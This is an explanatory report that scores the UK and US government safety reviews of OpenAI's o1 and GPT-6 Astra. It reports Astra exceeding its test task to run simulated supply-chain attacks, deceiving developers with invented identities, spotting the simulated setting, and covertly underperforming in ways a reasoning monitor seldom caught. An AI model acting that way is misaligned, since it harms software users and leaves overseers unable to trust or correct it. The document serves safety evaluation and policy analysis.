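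UK AISI tested Astra before release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the findings. After agents had attacked real open-source projects, the institute built a new test to see whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack unprompted. Such an attack plants harmful code in software that other people build on. The institute gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so nothing Astra did could reach a real system.

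It did so in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Astra wrote harmful code for projects outside the exercise, invented identities to deceive those projects' developers, and made honest contributions first to win their trust. It often asked the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. When the testers ruled out internet access more explicitly, the attacks fell to 2 in 500.

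That fall suggests that clear instructions help a great deal. But if a company ran 1,200 agents at once, as OpenAI did in July, even a 0.4% rate would produce about five attacks.

UK AISI's own report, published on 28 September, found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports rates of 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. The earlier figure for Astra was 12%, or 60 attacks in 499 runs, which implies a true rate of roughly 9% to 15%, so chance can't explain the difference. The later figure must come from a different set-up, model version or way of counting, so the two aren't directly comparable.

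The comparison with Sol is the most useful part, because OpenAI's own testing had favored Astra. The company planted tempting targets around very hard hacking tasks. Sol attacked these targets in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. At launch, OpenAI told customers that Astra was better aligned than Sol, meaning that it kept more reliably to what people intended. UK AISI's test suggests that this improvement did not carry over to every situation. Six days after launch, OpenAI revised the card to stress that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model will behave reliably elsewhere.

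There are two reasons for caution about the British result. First, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment wasn't real, the test would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real systems. UK AISI was running further experiments on this when the card appeared. Second, ordinary customers get the model with its classifiers on.

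Other British results make the finding harder to dismiss, because they concern OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning, which is meant to catch such behaviour. UK AISI found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra could also solve maths problems that take a person about 31 minutes, up from under 4 minutes. Both abilities could help a model hide what it is doing. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and ran out of time for the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

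### Dates, and the American role

In both cases, OpenAI had findings from the government testers by release day, but neither set of documents says when the testing took place. The institutes mention a "limited period of access" to o1, and UK AISI mentions a limited amount of time with Astra. OpenAI did specify that Apollo Research, a private tester, had three days with Astra.

The joint report on o1 came out on 18 December 2024, 13 days after the model's release. Astra's first customers could read a summary of the British findings on launch day, but it included no figure for Sol on the supply-chain test, so they couldn't compare the two models on that test until 25 days later.

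American officials played a large, visible part in the o1 review. US AISI ran its own tests, and cyber specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the model's attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were.

Much less is known about any government review of Astra. Sam Altman called the government's review "productive", so one very probably took place. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, lists the US government among the model's first testers but names no agency or test. The system card's sections on outside testing credit UK AISI and several private organisations, but no US agency. CAISI could have tested Astra under its agreement with OpenAI. The NSA could also have run its classified benchmark, since OpenAI itself rates Astra as Critical, which makes it an obvious candidate for a covered frontier model. No public document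 confirms either test.

The American review of Astra therefore gets a 0 for publication on the eight questions. It gets a 1 for the power to delay a release, because officials had taken Anthropic's models off the market in June without published criteria. The other six answers are "not disclosed", so its total is between 1 and 13 out of 16.

### The scores

The Astra column covers only UK AISI's review.

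| Question | o1 (December 2024) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Independent reviewer | **2.** Two governments ran separate tests | **2.** UK AISI designed its own tests and published a result that undercut OpenAI's claim |
| 2. Deep enough access | **1.** Not all safeguards were in place, but faults with tools held the model back | **1.** Raw reasoning and no cyber classifiers, but reasoning is a poor guide to whether Astra is holding back |
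| 3. Enough time | **1.** Full set of tests run twice; upper limit of abilities not found | **1.** About 1,000 runs of the supply-chain test; agent tests of monitoring unfinished |
| 4. Main risks covered | **1.** Cyber, biology and software abilities; no test of safeguards | **1.** Unrequested attacks, sabotage and monitoring; no British test of jailbreaks or biology reported |
| 5. Fixed and retested | **Not disclosed.** OpenAI received initial findings before release | **Not disclosed.** OpenAI reports no specific fix for the attacks |
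| 6. Could delay release | **1.** OpenAI's own rating rule could have stopped it | **1.** Officials had the means, but no published criteria |
| 7. Results published | **1.** Detailed report 13 days after release; UK biology results withheld | **2.** Main findings and limits on release day; own report 25 days later |
| 8. Testing after release | **Not disclosed** | **1.** Follow-up experiments under way at launch; tests of the released version not reported |
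| Total out of 16 | **7 to 11** | **9 to 11** |

UK AISI saw more of Astra than an ordinary customer would, and the same access would have earned a mark of 2 for an earlier model. It falls slightly short of a 2 for Astra because deliberate underperformance is harder to detect in this model. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor reading its reasoning caught this less than 11% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concedes that if Astra underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

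The mark for coverage reflects an important gap in the jailbreak testing described in the card. OpenAI and four private organisations ran tests and, encouragingly, found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. But the card doesn't list UK AISI, which broke GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round, as a tester.

### Why two questions outweigh the total

A review can score 14 out of 16 and still be nearly worthless if its one 0 is for question 4 or question 6. A 0 for question 4 means the testers never looked at the dangers that matter, even though they had plenty of time and access. They could publish an honest report and retest every small flaw they found, but a model that could help build a weapon would pass.

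Question 6 matters because some flaws, such as a dangerous ability or a tendency to attack systems without being asked, take longer to deal with than a single jailbreak. If the launch date can't move, the company releases the model with the flaw.

The chance that a review stops a flaw of that kind from reaching the public is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance that the company then waits. To use invented numbers, if a reviewer finds 90% of such flaws but companies never delay a launch, the review stops 0.90 × 0 = 0% of them. If a weaker reviewer finds 40% and companies wait half the time, the review stops 0.40 × 0.50 = 20%. Adding up marks hides this, because a high mark for publication seems to make up for a 0 elsewhere.

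Both reviews in the table score 1 rather than 0 on each of these two questions, which is a weak pass but enough to show that neither was a mere endorsement. The o1 review found nothing serious enough to show how OpenAI would have responded. The Astra review did raise a serious concern, and the release went ahead. OpenAI had already delayed parts of the work because of its own concerns, but no public document links the British finding to any change in the model, its safeguards or the launch date.

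The American review of Astra had some power to delay the release, but it can't be judged this way because outsiders don't know what it tested.

### Where two fair assessors might differ

Some of these marks are close calls, including UK AISI's for independence. A strict assessor could take off a point because the British government has an agreement with OpenAI that covers investment. The argument for full marks is that the institute published a finding OpenAI can't have welcomed.

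The coverage score depends on whether the assessor counts one reviewer or everyone who tested the model. SecureBio tested Astra's biological abilities and Irregular tested its hacking abilities, so UK AISI may have been sensible to test other areas. An assessor who counts all of this testing could give Astra a 2.

The absence of any reported fixes is harder to interpret. The table treats it as missing information, but an assessor could reasonably score it 0, because a company that had fixed an embarrassing flaw would have good reason to mention it in its own system card. For publication, an assessor who values detail more than speed might give the o1 report a 2, since it lists every model's success rate on every Cybench task.

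These choices can change how the reviews rank. Astra totals 8 if it gets a 1 for independence and a 0 for fixes, while o1 totals 8 to 12 if it gets a 2 for publication. A gap of two or three points between reviews therefore means very little.

Assessors may also disagree about how alarming the Astra evidence is. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on LessWrong, argues that several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment go beyond the evidence, and that some of its apparently better behaviour could be a warning sign. A reader who accepts this will see the British result as confirmation. A reader more impressed by the fall to 2 attacks in 500 may think the problem was manageable and OpenAI was right to release the model.

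That disagreement matters most for question 6. The first reader could give Astra a 0 because a bad result came in and nothing was delayed. The second could keep the 1, and would reason that this result didn't justify a delay, so it doesn't show that a worse one would have been ignored.
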